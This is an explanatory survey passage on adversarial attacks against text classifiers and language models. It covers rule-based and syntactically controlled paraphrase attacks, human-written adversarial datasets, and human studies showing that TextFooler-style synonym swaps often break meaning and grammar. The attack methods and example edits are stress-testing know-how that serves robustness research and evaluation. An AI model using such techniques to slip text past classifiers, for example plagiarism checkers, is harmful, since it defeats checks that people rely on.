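Replacing "good" with "great" is the same edit in both cases, but its probability is 0.10 in one and 0.20 in the other. It is lower for "good movie" because "good film" is a near-perfect alternative and takes up much of the available probability. After the division, both edits score 0.29. The score is capped at 1 for cases where the translators give a paraphrase a higher probability than the original.

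The team also needed a cut-off score below which a paraphrase no longer counts as equivalent. Crowdworkers judged whether candidate adversaries kept the original meaning, and the team chose the score that best separated the equivalent ones from the rest. This score minimised entropy, a measure of how mixed the two groups are. The cut-off was 0.0008, so a paraphrase can pass even if it is a thousand times less probable than the original.

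A low cut-off makes some sense because a sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so a few ordinary changes shrink it quickly. The cut-off is still lenient for short texts. The slides give "Movie good" a probability of 0.001 as a paraphrase of "Good movie", which makes its score about 0.003, well above the cut-off.

To attack a model, the program generates paraphrases and tries them on the model until the answer changes or the score falls below the cut-off. In one example, the model correctly answered "pink" to a question about a photograph, "What color is the tray?" The paraphrases below are listed from the highest score to the lowest.

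| Candidate | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the tray? | Green | Equivalent, so a real error |
| Which color is the tray? | Green | Equivalent, so a real error |
| What color is it? | Green | Close enough to be useful |
| What color is tray? | Pink | Answer unchanged |
| How color is tray? | Green | Ungrammatical, so not useful |

The first candidate is enough to show a clear failure, since an American and a British spelling of the same question got different answers. Ordinary users could easily run into this. "What color is it?" is a more debatable paraphrase because it keeps the meaning only if the photograph makes clear what "it" is.

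The attack needs even less access than TextFooler, because it uses only the model's answers, not its confidence scores. But these answers don't guide the search, so after each failure the attack tries the next paraphrase.

### From single paraphrases to rules

A developer would have trouble seeing what thousands of separate failures had in common, so Ribeiro and colleagues generalised them into search-and-replace rules. For example, the rule "movie → film" replaces the first "movie" in a text with "film".

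The program first collects adversaries for every example the model gets right in a dataset, then proposes several rules for each adversary. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" fools the model, the narrowest rule is "What → Which". The program also proposes rules that include neighbouring words or their parts of speech, such as "What color → Which color" and "What + noun → Which + noun".

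Next, a filter removes rules that change the meaning too often. A rule stays only if at least 90% of the sentences it produces count as equivalent to their originals. "What → Which" fails because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?" Requiring a noun after "what" avoids this problem.

The last automatic step picks a short list, since nobody wants to read hundreds of rules. The program looks for the set of rules R that maximises

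Σₓ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x))

where r(x) is the text after applying rule r, and SEA is 1 if the result is an equivalent text that changes the model's answer and 0 otherwise. Each text counts once, at the score of the best rule that breaks it, so a second rule that breaks the same texts adds little.

Suppose "What + noun → Which + noun" breaks four questions with a score of 0.5 each, for a total of 2.0. "What color → Which color" breaks three of the same four, for a total of 1.5 by itself. "Where is → Where's" breaks two other questions with a score of 0.4 each, for a total of 0.8. The program takes the first rule, then recalculates what each remaining rule would add. The color rule now adds nothing, so the program takes "Where is → Where's" next. Finding the best set is intractable in general, but this greedy method is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%,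 of the best possible total. A person then reviews the list and keeps the rules that reveal real bugs.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the method on three models: BiDAF, which answers questions about a paragraph; a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images; and fastText, a simple word-based classifier, which they used on film reviews. The last column gives the share of previously correct answers that each rule made wrong.

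| Model | Rule | Example and change of answer | Share flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | ? → ?? | "How long is the Rhine??": 1,230 km → more than 1,050,000 | 3% |
| Paragraphs | What + past-tense verb → And what + verb | "And what did Tesla develop in 1887?": an induction motor → laboratory | 2% |
| Images | What + noun → Which + noun | "Which color is the jet?": gray → white | 3.9% |
| Images | Who is, what has → Who's, what's | "Who's holding the baby?": woman → man | 3.3% |
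| Images | color → colour | "What colour is the jet?": gray → blue | 2.2% |
| Images | Where is, how is → Where's, how's | "Where's the jet?": sky → airport | 2.1% |
| Film reviews | is → was | "Ray Charles was legendary": positive → negative | 4% |
| Film reviews | movie → film | "Yeah, the film pretty much sucked": negative → positive | 2% |
| Film reviews | film → movie | "Excellent movie": positive → negative | 1% |

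An extra question mark made the model wrongly answer the question about the Rhine with the population of Cologne, which appears in the same paragraph.

These shares are not directly comparable with TextFooler's much higher success rates, because each rule makes one fixed edit wherever it applies. The four image rules together flipped more than 10% of the correct answers. The models were also prone to error without these edits. The image model got 44.4% of unaltered questions wrong, and the review classifier was trained on one site's reviews and tested on another's.

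The strongest argument for rules is that they help a developer find the cause of a failure. The image model's training questions all began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how", so none began with "which". Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the trouble with "colour" comes from mostly American training data. In the two film rules, "film" pushed reviews towards positive and "movie" pushed them towards negative, which suggests that the classifier had learned to associate "film" with praise. That pattern would be much harder to spot in a set of separately altered reviews.

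### The rules that people rejected

The 90% filter relies on the same automatic score that produced the paraphrases, so it shares that score's mistakes. When 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing reviewed the rules, they accepted an average of 17.3 out of 20 for film reviews but only 8.7 out of 20 for image questions. Three of the rejected image rules show what went wrong:

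- **on → in** turned "What is on?" into "What is in?"
- **are → is** produced "Where is the people gathered?"
- **verb + on → verb** turned "What are the planes parked on?" into "What are the planes parked?"

Ribeiro and colleagues attribute such errors to a scorer that penalises changed prepositions too little and favours common words. Prepositions matter a lot in questions about pictures, where "on the table" and "in the table" refer to different places. The second rule mainly damages the grammar, so the reviewers seem to have judged more than meaning.

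They were generous in other cases. At least 20 of the 26 accepted "is → was", although "Ray Charles was legendary" doesn't mean quite the same as "Ray Charles is legendary". The review is positive either way, so the altered text is valid for sentiment analysis even if it isn't strictly "semantically equivalent".

Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that translation-based paraphrasing is inaccurate on long texts, so their method works only on single sentences. They add that it tends to keep the original structure, so it rarely produces anything like the rearranged sentence about American drama.

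### Forcing a sentence into a new structure

Iyyer and colleagues aimed to change sentence structure directly. Training their syntactically controlled paraphrase network required millions of sentence pairs with the same meaning but different structures.

Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *ParaNMT-50M*, had built such a collection from 51 million pairs of Czech and English sentences, many of them film subtitles. They translated each Czech sentence into English by machine, which took more than 10,000 hours of processor time, and paired the result with the existing English sentence. They chose this source partly because its sentences were short and varied in structure.

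Some pairs are close, such as "it was good in spite of the taste" and "despite the flavor, it felt good". Others are much looser, like "so, what's half an hour?" and "half an hour won't kill you". Two experts rated 500 pairs from five ranges of an automatic similarity score. They rated 86% of the pairs from the top range as strong paraphrases, and 2% of those from the bottom range. Wieting and Gimpel estimate that the collection holds about 30 million strong paraphrases, which leaves some 20 million weaker ones.

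Iyyer and colleagues then ran a parser, a program that labels grammatical structure, over the pairs. For "She drove home.", the parser's output is

(S (NP (PRP)) (VP (VBD) (NP (NN))) (.))

This describes a sentence (S) made of a noun phrase (NP), "she", and a verb phrase (VP), "drove home". The inner labels mark the pronoun, the past-tense verb and the noun. A full parse can run to hundreds of symbols, too many to ask a user to write, so the team uses only the top two levels as a template, here S → NP VP.

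The system works in two stages because templates by themselves gave poor results. In early tests, a paraphraser that received only a template lost much of the original meaning and often wrote short, formulaic sentences. The team therefore trained two networks:

1. The parse generator takes the original sentence's parse and the target template, and fills in a complete target parse.
2. The paraphraser takes the original sentence and the complete parse, and writes the new sentence one word at a time. For each word, it uses the previous word, a weighted summary of the original sentence and a weighted summary of the target parse. The weights change as it goes, so it can concentrate on the part of the structure it is currently writing.

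For example, the system can turn "The man is standing in the water at the base of a waterfall" into "The man, at the base of the waterfall, is standing in the water" by using a template that puts a prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb. A natural language inference model correctly judged that the original made "A man is standing in the water at the base of a waterfall" definitely true. After the rewording, the model judged that statement neither definitely true nor definitely false.

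The system chooses from the 20 most common templates in the training data. A filter then discards outputs whose word and phrase overlap with the original is below 0.5 or whose similarity score is below 0.7. That score seems to come from averaging vectors for words and three-letter fragments. If so, changing the word order would barely affect it. This would be a weakness in a filter for rearranged sentences, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would score as nearly identical.

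### Does it produce good paraphrases?

Iyyer and colleagues compared their network with plain back-translation, which translated English into Czech and back without controlling structure. Three crowdworkers rated each of 100 filtered paraphrases.

| System | Grammatical paraphrase | Ungrammatical paraphrase | Not a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with full parses | 63.7% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
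| Network with templates | 62.3% | 19.3% | 18.3% |
| Back-translation | 65.0% | 17.3% | 17.7% |

Controlling the structure therefore reduced quality little, if at all. Quality was moderate, since nearly one output in five differed in meaning from the original sentence even after filtering.

With templates, the network's output also matched the requested structure only 51.6% of the time, or 64.5% when the team supplied the correct full parse. Exact matching is a strict test because one extra phrase counts as a miss. Back-translation, which had no target to follow, matched the same structures only 11.1% of the time and kept the original sentence's template 28.7% of the time.

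The attack targeted LSTMs with 83.1% accuracy on film reviews and 82.1% on SICK, a set of short, simple inference examples. Each system produced ten paraphrases per example. An example counted as broken if the model classified the original correctly but got at least one of its paraphrases wrong. Crowdworkers then checked 100 of each system's successful paraphrases to see whether the original label still applied.

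| System | Task | Examples broken | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled paraphrases | Film reviews | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| Back-translation | Film reviews | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| Controlled paraphrases | Inference | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| Back-translation | Inference | 20.4% | 81.0% |

Controlled paraphrasing broke about twice as many film reviews as the other system and two-thirds more inference examples. With 100 texts per system, the differences in validity could be chance. Multiplying the two columns gives about 32 valid breaks per 100 film reviews for controlled paraphrasing and 14 for the other system. For inference, the figures are 26 and 17. These are rough estimates, because an example with one invalid paraphrase might have another that is valid.

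Neither system used the target's responses while generating text. The network used ten templates drawn at random from its list of 20, yet it broke two in five film reviews. This is better evidence of fragility to ordinary rewording than a high success rate would be from a search that keeps changing a text until the target fails. Iyyer and colleagues suggest choosing templates based on the target's responses, which would make their method a guided attack like TextFooler.

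They also retrained both LSTMs with controlled paraphrases added to the training data. The share of broken examples fell from 41.8% to 31.4% for film reviews and from 33.8% to 19.8% for inference, with almost no change in accuracy on normal text. The tests used the same templates as the training, so they didn't measure robustness to other structures.

### When the template does not fit

Many failures occur when the requested structure doesn't suit the sentence. Given "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes", one template produced "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief", which is a reasonable paraphrase. Another produced "look at the time the thief comes". Iyyer and colleagues mark only the second as a failure, but a third output, "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?", also changes the meaning.

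A template can also lack room for part of the sentence. In one original sentence, a man named Grishanov thinks that Zacharias didn't deserve to die, and notices the irony of his own situation. A parsing error led to a template with no place for Grishanov, so in the paraphrase Zacharias notices the irony.

For sentiment analysis, the main danger is losing the words that carry the opinion. One reviewer called a film's characters "very creatively constructed from figure to backstory", which the network paraphrased as "often built from memory to backstory". The classifier's output changed from positive to negative, but the paraphrase had also lost much of the praise. A much cleaner success rearranged "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "In watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", which keeps the meaning.

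Kassem and Saad (2024) later reported a less favorable result for the method in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*. They had three annotators judge 33 of the network's film-review attacks and found 51.5% valid. The sample is small, and they had removed all punctuation from the texts, which may have hurt a system whose templates often include commas. In *Adversarial GLUE*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), the network's success rate on film reviews fell from 65.4% to 6.9% after curation, which also removed examples that failed to fool other models.

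Kassem and Saad's own attack makes the change that Iyyer and colleagues had suggested. They train a language model to paraphrase, rewarding it equally for lowering the target's confidence in the correct label and for keeping the meaning. A separate inference model measures how well the meaning is kept by checking whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other. Annotators judged 72% of 36 examples valid.

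### Rewording questions for large language models

Researchers now use paraphrases to check whether large language models give consistent answers. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording multiple-choice questions from the ARC benchmark lowered the accuracy of two models with about 7 billion parameters by 6 to 10 percentage points. These figures aren't comparable with the 41.8% for film reviews, where an example counted as broken if any of ten paraphrases worked. The drop in average accuracy can also understate how many answers changed, because a rewording that corrects one answer offsets one that spoils another.

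Larger models usually do better, but *RoParQ* (2025) still found inconsistent answers when it tested open and proprietary models on reworded questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared 34 models and found that paraphrasing changed their accuracy but left their ranking largely intact.

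## The case for human writers

The case for human writers rests largely on their ability to notice when an edit changes a text's meaning. The paraphrase network of Iyyer and colleagues dropped most of the praise from a film review, and the result passed the system's filters. A person rewording the same review would have noticed the loss. People can also choose which weakness to test and invent edits that nobody has programmed.

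### How people write breaks

Most projects followed some version of the same loop:

1. The writer sees how the model behaves, either live or in a sample of its past answers.
2. The writer chooses a correct answer and writes or edits a text to match it.
3. The model answers. If it gets the text right, the writer can usually revise and try again.
4. Other people read the text and decide whether the writer's label is correct.

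In the 2017 contest run by Ettinger and colleagues, people edited existing sentences without live feedback from the systems they were trying to fool. "Builder" teams trained systems to classify film reviews and ran them on 500 new sentences. "Breaker" teams studied the answers, then picked sentences from another set of 500 and edited them, pairing each original with its changed version. The builders then ran their systems on these pairs, so breakers couldn't revise an edit that failed to fool any system. The organisers made breakers start from existing sentences to give the systems a reasonable chance of success.

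In *Adversarial NLI*, crowdworkers received a passage and a target label, and had to write a statement from scratch that fit the label but fooled the model. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The target label was "definitely correct", so the writer stated that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, and the model chose "neither". After each attempt, workers saw the model's probability for all three labels and could try again a limited number of times. Those who succeeded also explained why the model might have failed. This writer suspected that the word "believed" had made the statement look uncertain. Two other people then checked the label, and a third broke any tie. Workers received a bonus for confirmed breaks.

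For *DynaSent* (2020), a sentiment analysis dataset, the team ran small pilots in which some workers edited a sentence from a real review and others started with nothing. The edited sentences were longer, more natural and more varied in vocabulary. Workers who started with nothing often found one trick and repeated it. Dozens of their sentences reported an opinion and then denied it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". The team switched entirely to editing. The writers for *Adversarial NLI* may have gained some of the same variety from having to write each statement about a particular passage.

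### Keeping or changing the answer on purpose

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Challenge AI's Mind*, object that machine edits can make a text unnatural and lose its meaning. Their example of a human-written alternative is a sarcastic complaint, "30 minutes to get a cup of tea, very good job", which a sentiment model classifies as positive. The writer knows the correct label because they meant the sentence as a complaint, whereas a synonym-swapping program reuses the original text's label, which may no longer apply after the edit.

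That assumption also limits what a program can find. All the searches described so far try to keep the correct answer the same, so they can reveal oversensitivity but not insensitivity. A fixed rule can reverse some answers, for example by adding "don't" to "I want some coffee", but a person can do it in almost any sentence. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website where people write breaks against live models. In its hate-speech project, trained analysts wrote a second version of about half their later entries, changing as little as possible to reverse the label. A model that gives both versions the same label is insensitive to the change.

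### Aiming at one weakness

The contest grew out of a criticism of ordinary training and testing. A system learns mainly from common cases, so it can get a rare construction wrong every time with little effect on its training error. Ettinger and colleagues give the example of negation, which a system can learn to ignore because it is infrequent. Test sentences from the same source contain just as few negations, so the system still scores well.

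The organisers wanted people, including linguists, to write uncommon but reasonable sentences that would show where a system's abilities end. They also hoped that builders would start to notice the assumptions in their own systems. A pair of sentences had to meet two requirements to be useful:

1. The system gets one sentence right and the other wrong.
2. The difference between the sentences is specific enough to give the failure an identifiable cause.

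One of their examples comes from a question-answering task that ran alongside the film reviews. In the original sentence, the team UCD became champions "by beating St Vincents in the final", and the question is "Who beat someone?" The edited version changes "by beating" to "when they beat". If a system correctly answers "UCD" for the original but "they" for the edited version, it has probably failed to connect the pronoun with the team.

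Even this pair leaves some doubt, because the edit also adds "when" and changes the form of the verb. The organisers acknowledged that firm conclusions require several pairs that test the same construction. They also found that some breakers had changed their sentences much more than a minimal pair allows.

An automatic attack that replaces a sixth of the words in a review makes the cause of a failure much harder to find. Like human writers, the search-and-replace rules of Ribeiro and colleagues can isolate a cause, such as the spelling "colour". But a human writer starts with a reason to expect the failure, which the test can then support or undermine.

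### Edits that no program lists

Wallace and colleagues argue that earlier automatic approaches "expose superficial patterns" and produce examples that are limited in complexity and diversity. They say this is because designers relied on safe edits, such as typos and contractions, to keep the texts valid.

Paraphrase networks have more freedom, but they mainly vary sentence structure and handle one sentence at a time. When Wallace and colleagues ran Iyyer and colleagues' network on short sentences from quiz questions, only 6 of the 200 outputs they checked kept all the original information. One output changed Percy Shelley's elegy on the death of John Keats into an elegy on the death of Percy Shelley.

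They instead recruited people who wrote questions for Quizbowl, a competition in which players hear a series of clues, from hardest to easiest, and can interrupt with the answer. Writers tried to make a system answer wrongly or as late as possible. A worked example about Johannes Brahms goes like this:

1. The writer begins with a clue that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed the composer some pieces on which he based a set of variations. The system identifies Brahms before the sentence ends.
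2. The writer notices that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, and describes him as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein instead. The system now guesses Frédéric Chopin.
3. The writer adds a clue containing the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", and the system gets Brahms again.
4. The writer puts the title into German, which fools the system.

The writer replaced "Karl Ferdinand Pohl" with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein", a substitute that no thesaurus lists. This required knowing who Pohl was and judging that a good player could still work out the answer.

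People could still answer the finished questions. At a test event, players correctly answered 89.7% of sixty new questions and 84.2% of sixty ordinary championship questions. That difference could be due to chance, but the players answered the new questions significantly earlier.

The criticism that automatic attacks are superficial applies more to the typos and contractions of 2017 and 2018 than to attacks in which a language model rewrites a whole text. A superficial edit can also reveal a serious problem if it produces a question that anyone might ask, such as "What colour is the tray?" The human writers often reworded text too. In a sample of 100 of their questions, 38% used a paraphrase to avoid familiar phrases, although many of these paraphrases changed much more than the sentence structure.

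Nie and colleagues also argue that human writers can keep a test useful for longer. Models soon master a fixed set of questions, but people can look for new weaknesses in each improved model. If a model relies on an accidental pattern in its training data, people can keep exploiting that reliance until further training removes it. An automatic attack can also run again on each new model, but it will try the same kinds of edit.

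### Time, money and wrong labels

Human breaks take much longer to produce than automatic ones. In *Adversarial NLI*, a confirmed break took an average of 283 seconds, while the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues needed about 5 seconds per successful inference example against a weaker model. The human writers' average rose from 199 seconds in the first round to 355 in the second, when they faced a stronger model.

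Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking an example for *Adversarial NLI* at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary inference datasets. Fewer than one example in ten was a confirmed break. If the $1.00 is an average over all examples, each confirmed break cost about $10.

Checking a sentence can cost more than writing it. Fu and colleagues paid writers 5 cents for each sentence that fooled the model, plus 5 cents if it belonged to a requested category. They also paid at least five people 1.6 cents each, or at least 8 cents in total, to judge every sentence that a writer had marked as a success.

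The checks are necessary because writers make many mistakes. Over all three rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, the model's label differed from the writer's on 18.54% of examples, but other people confirmed only 9.52% as model errors. More than a third of the apparent errors went unconfirmed in the first round, and just over half in the later rounds. Perhaps writers facing a stronger model turn to borderline cases on which people also disagree. The 2017 contest scored systems on the breakers' own labels, some of which Ettinger and colleagues later found questionable.

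### Writers' habits and the model they see

A model trained on human breaks might learn the style of particular writers. To test this, Nie and colleagues kept some writers' work out of the training data and used it only for testing. The three models trained on all the data scored 3 to 5 percentage points lower on these writers' examples than on the whole test set. Nie and colleagues call this difference negligible, but it suggests a modest effect. Models trained on none of the new data scored about the same on both, so these examples were probably no harder than the rest.

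Breaks also depend on which model the writers were trying to fool. Wallace and colleagues had people write questions against a word-matching search engine and a recurrent neural network. Questions aimed at the search engine also fooled the neural models, but those aimed at the neural network had little effect on the search engine.

Scores in the third round of *Adversarial NLI* also depend on which model the writers targeted. The writers tried to fool a group of models based on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. These models scored 20.4% on that round's test set, while an ordinary BERT model with similar training scored 33.4%, about the same as guessing. The difference is partly due to selection, because the test set contained only examples that had fooled the RoBERTa models. A low score for the target model therefore can't show how it compares with other models. Kiela and colleagues recommend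 having people try to fool several different kinds of model at once.

Human breaks may also differ from the questions that people normally ask. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Training on the adversarial questions usually improved models' results on other adversarial sets but worsened them on a varied set of other tests. A review of language benchmarks, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), warns that adversarial datasets can overemphasise rare events and that writers may concentrate on a few properties of one model. The failure rate on breaks is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model fails in ordinary use.

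### Can people find the weak spots?

Ribeiro and colleagues object that writing breaks by hand is too hard, even for experts. The writer has to think of a wording that keeps the meaning and also guess where the model is weak. Most wordings that keep the meaning won't fool the model, and many edits that would fool it change the meaning.

The 26 people who reviewed the machine-made rules first tried to write their own, which took an average of 16.9 minutes for image questions and 12.9 minutes for film reviews. Reviewing the machine's rules took 10.1 and 5.4 minutes. But writing a rule is harder than breaking a single sentence, because a rule has to work across a whole dataset.

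Defenders of human writing can reply that writers don't have to guess, because they can see the model's answers and an explanation of each prediction. Seeing the answers is a weak reply to Ribeiro and colleagues, whose experts and crowdworkers already saw the model's predictions instantly when they edited the text. They did not see explanations, so the question is how much explanations add.

Wallace and colleagues report that editing the highlighted words often fooled the system. Several writers said the interface was most useful for exposing overused clues. One had not realised that Kraków becoming a free city was a stock clue about the Congress of Vienna until the system recognised it immediately. But another writer followed the highlights through several revisions of a question about the politician Huey Long, failed to fool the neural network and gave up. The study also had no comparison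 group writing without highlights.

Fu and colleagues compared two groups of crowdworkers, 112 people in all. One group wrote from scratch, without explanations of the model's predictions. The other could edit a sentence that had already fooled the model, with colours showing how each word affected the prediction. The second group spent about 14% less time per attempt, but both groups succeeded about 38% of the time. Because the second group had both the colours and a starting sentence, the study can't separate their effects.

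A more informative experiment comes from Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. Their 173 participants edited hotel reviews to change a classifier's verdict of "genuine" or "fake", without changing the experience that the review described. They had three minutes per review and saw the classifier's confidence as they typed. Different groups practised with different explanations, then worked on other reviews without them. These are the results for BERT:

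| Explanation during practice | Verdicts changed with explanation visible | Verdicts changed without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simpler model | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Word weights plus lists of influential words | 40.6% | 31.6% |

LIME and integrated gradients both highlight words that seem to matter in one particular text. LIME estimates this from slightly altered versions of the text, and integrated gradients uses the model's gradients. The word weights come from a simple classifier trained to imitate BERT, so they show which words matter across many reviews. Integrated gradients and both kinds of word weights clearly helped while they were visible. Only the word weights with lists gave a clear improvement in changed verdicts after the explanations were removed.

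The middle column is more relevant to writing breaks, because a writer can normally keep the explanation on screen. LIME's poor result may partly explain why Fu and colleagues, who also used it, found no increase in success. However, people are only about 60% accurate at spotting fake reviews, so the participants had little knowledge of their own to use. Explanations might add less for film reviews, where a writer already has ideas about what could confuse a model.

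### Which of these claims can be tested

Experiments can test most of these arguments. If writers control meaning better, more of their examples should be valid. The objection about weak spots can be tested by comparing how often people and automatic attacks fool the same system. If automatic attacks are superficial, people should find kinds of failure that those attacks miss.

The claim about identifiable causes is only partly testable. Running a system on a pair shows whether it gets one sentence right and the other wrong, but someone has to judge whether the difference between the sentences is specific enough to suggest a cause. New pairs with the same difference can then test that cause. Success rates can't determine whether one well-explained failure is worth five minutes of a person's time, because that depends on what the developer wants to learn.

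## Do automatic attacks keep the meaning and grammar of the text?

A synonym-swapping program reuses the original text's label, so it can record a success even when a swap has made the model's new answer correct. Jin and colleagues said TextFooler's advantages included preserving a text's meaning, its grammar and the category people would choose for it. Yet in one successful attack on BERT, TextFooler changed the description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

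Morris and colleagues published that example in 2020, when they checked TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. They proposed that a successful attack must fool the model and also meet whichever of four constraints the situation requires:

- **Semantics:** the altered text means the same as the original.
- **Grammaticality:** the edit adds no grammatical errors.
- **Overlap:** the two texts share most of their characters or words.
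- **Non-suspicion:** a reader would not suspect that anyone had modified the text.

Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, but someone sharing an illegal PDF with willing readers can leave obvious edits in it as long as the content survives. Synonym attacks are designed to meet all four constraints, while character flips are not required to preserve grammar and paraphrases are not required to overlap with the original wording.

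Keeping a text's label is a separate requirement from keeping its meaning, and for many tasks it is easier. In a lukewarm film review, TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens". A reader would probably give both versions the same label but would not say they mean the same thing. Much of the disagreement about these attacks comes from studies that used readers' judgments of the label to draw conclusions about meaning, or the reverse.

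### What readers thought of the swaps

Morris and colleagues drew 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset. They showed crowdworkers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning. Ten people rated each pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the team set the pass mark at an average of 4 (agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, so readers were unsure whether the first preserved meaning and leaned toward disagreeing that the second did. Readers also often disagreed with each other. On a typical pair, only about five of the ten chose the most common rating.

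In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers judge individual word swaps. The swaps came from four attacks on BERT models that classified news stories and business reviews: TextFooler, BAE, PWWS (which takes its synonyms from WordNet) and BERT-Attack (which uses BERT's own predictions with a very loose similarity limit). The crowdworkers saw 100 swaps from each attack, each in a short fragment of text, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the swap preserved the meaning. The share of swaps rated above "somewhat agree" was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

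Most attacks change several words, so the team estimated how often every swap in a text would be acceptable:

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of single swaps that readers accept. With TextFooler's q of 0.24, a text has a 24% chance of being valid after one swap, 5.8% after two and 1.4% after three. Averaging over each attack's outputs gives an estimate of about 4% valid texts for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. From this, the team concludes that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning.

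That range is a calculation, not a direct count of valid texts, and it assumes that each swap is good or bad independently of the others. Hauser and colleagues argue that the true share is probably even lower, since readers are less forgiving of several changes at once. But the share could be higher if good swaps cluster in the same texts. For example, if 24 texts in 100 contained only good swaps and the other 76 only bad ones, 24% of the texts would be valid however many words the attack changed. The ratings of single swaps are firmer evidence, and they already show that many swaps are bad.

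Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 participants about both label and meaning, using more than 3,000 original and altered texts. The altered texts came from nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which had been trained to classify film and business reviews. Participants first labelled texts one at a time, without seeing any originals. Later they compared other altered texts with their originals and rated how well the meaning survived, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes). Six of the nine attacks appear below.

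| Texts | Readers chose the original label | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | Not applicable |

TextFooler shows most clearly the difference between preserving a text's label and preserving its meaning. Its label score was not significantly below that of unaltered texts, but its meaning score was only about halfway between "somehow" and "almost" preserved. BAE did poorly on both measures. Its label score of 55% is close to chance with two labels, and far below the 84% to 85% that its developers had reported.

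Across all nine attacks, readers chose a different label for 28% of altered texts and 11% of unaltered ones, so the attacks account for roughly 17 percentage points. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled small and large edits equally, up to 40% of the words, which may not match what an attack normally produces. This probably didn't affect the label results much, because they found no correlation between edit size and readers' choice of label.

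Wang and colleagues got a much worse result when they built *Adversarial GLUE*, a test set covering five language tasks. They applied 14 attack methods and had crowdworkers label the output. At least four of five workers agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the generated examples. The team says the other 90% or so either changed the meaning or misled people as well as the model.

Requiring four votes out of five is stricter than counting single answers, but that alone can't explain the gap. If each reader independently had a 72% chance of choosing the original label, as in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, at least four of five would choose it 57% of the time. The tasks probably matter more. *Adversarial GLUE* includes natural language inference and judging whether two questions are duplicates, where changing one word can easily change the correct answer. A film review usually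 has other words that point to the original label.

### Grammar and suspicious wording

To check grammar, Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool, a proofreading program that works mainly from handwritten rules. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples, 32% of the genetic attack's, and 38% overall. Many were errors people rarely make. For example, "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick". Across 3,115 altered texts, cases of "a" before a plural rose from 20 to 294, and "to" before the wrong form of a verb, as in "to knew", rose from 2 to 123.

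These figures may be too low, because LanguageTool misses many mistakes. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of altered texts, while people who compared texts with their originals saw new errors in 40.6%.

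A text can look odd even when its grammar is correct. Morris and colleagues mixed genuine short film reviews with TextFooler's versions and asked people which ones a computer had altered. People were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They caught 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly suspected 19% of the genuine ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested a larger group on a wider range of attacks and got similar results: participants caught 60.3% of the altered texts and wrongly suspected 21.4% of the genuine ones. When participants knew how many words an attack had changed, they could pick out about half of the changed words.

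*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, *Computational Linguistics*, 2025) reports more favorable results for the attacks. Crowdworkers rated each short film review from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it without alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Genuine reviews averaged 2.05 and altered ones 2.42. Reviews altered by TextFooler and the genetic attack averaged 2.24 and 2.23, not significantly more suspicious than the genuine reviews. The averages were 2.68 for BAE and 2.55 for an attack that adds typing errors.

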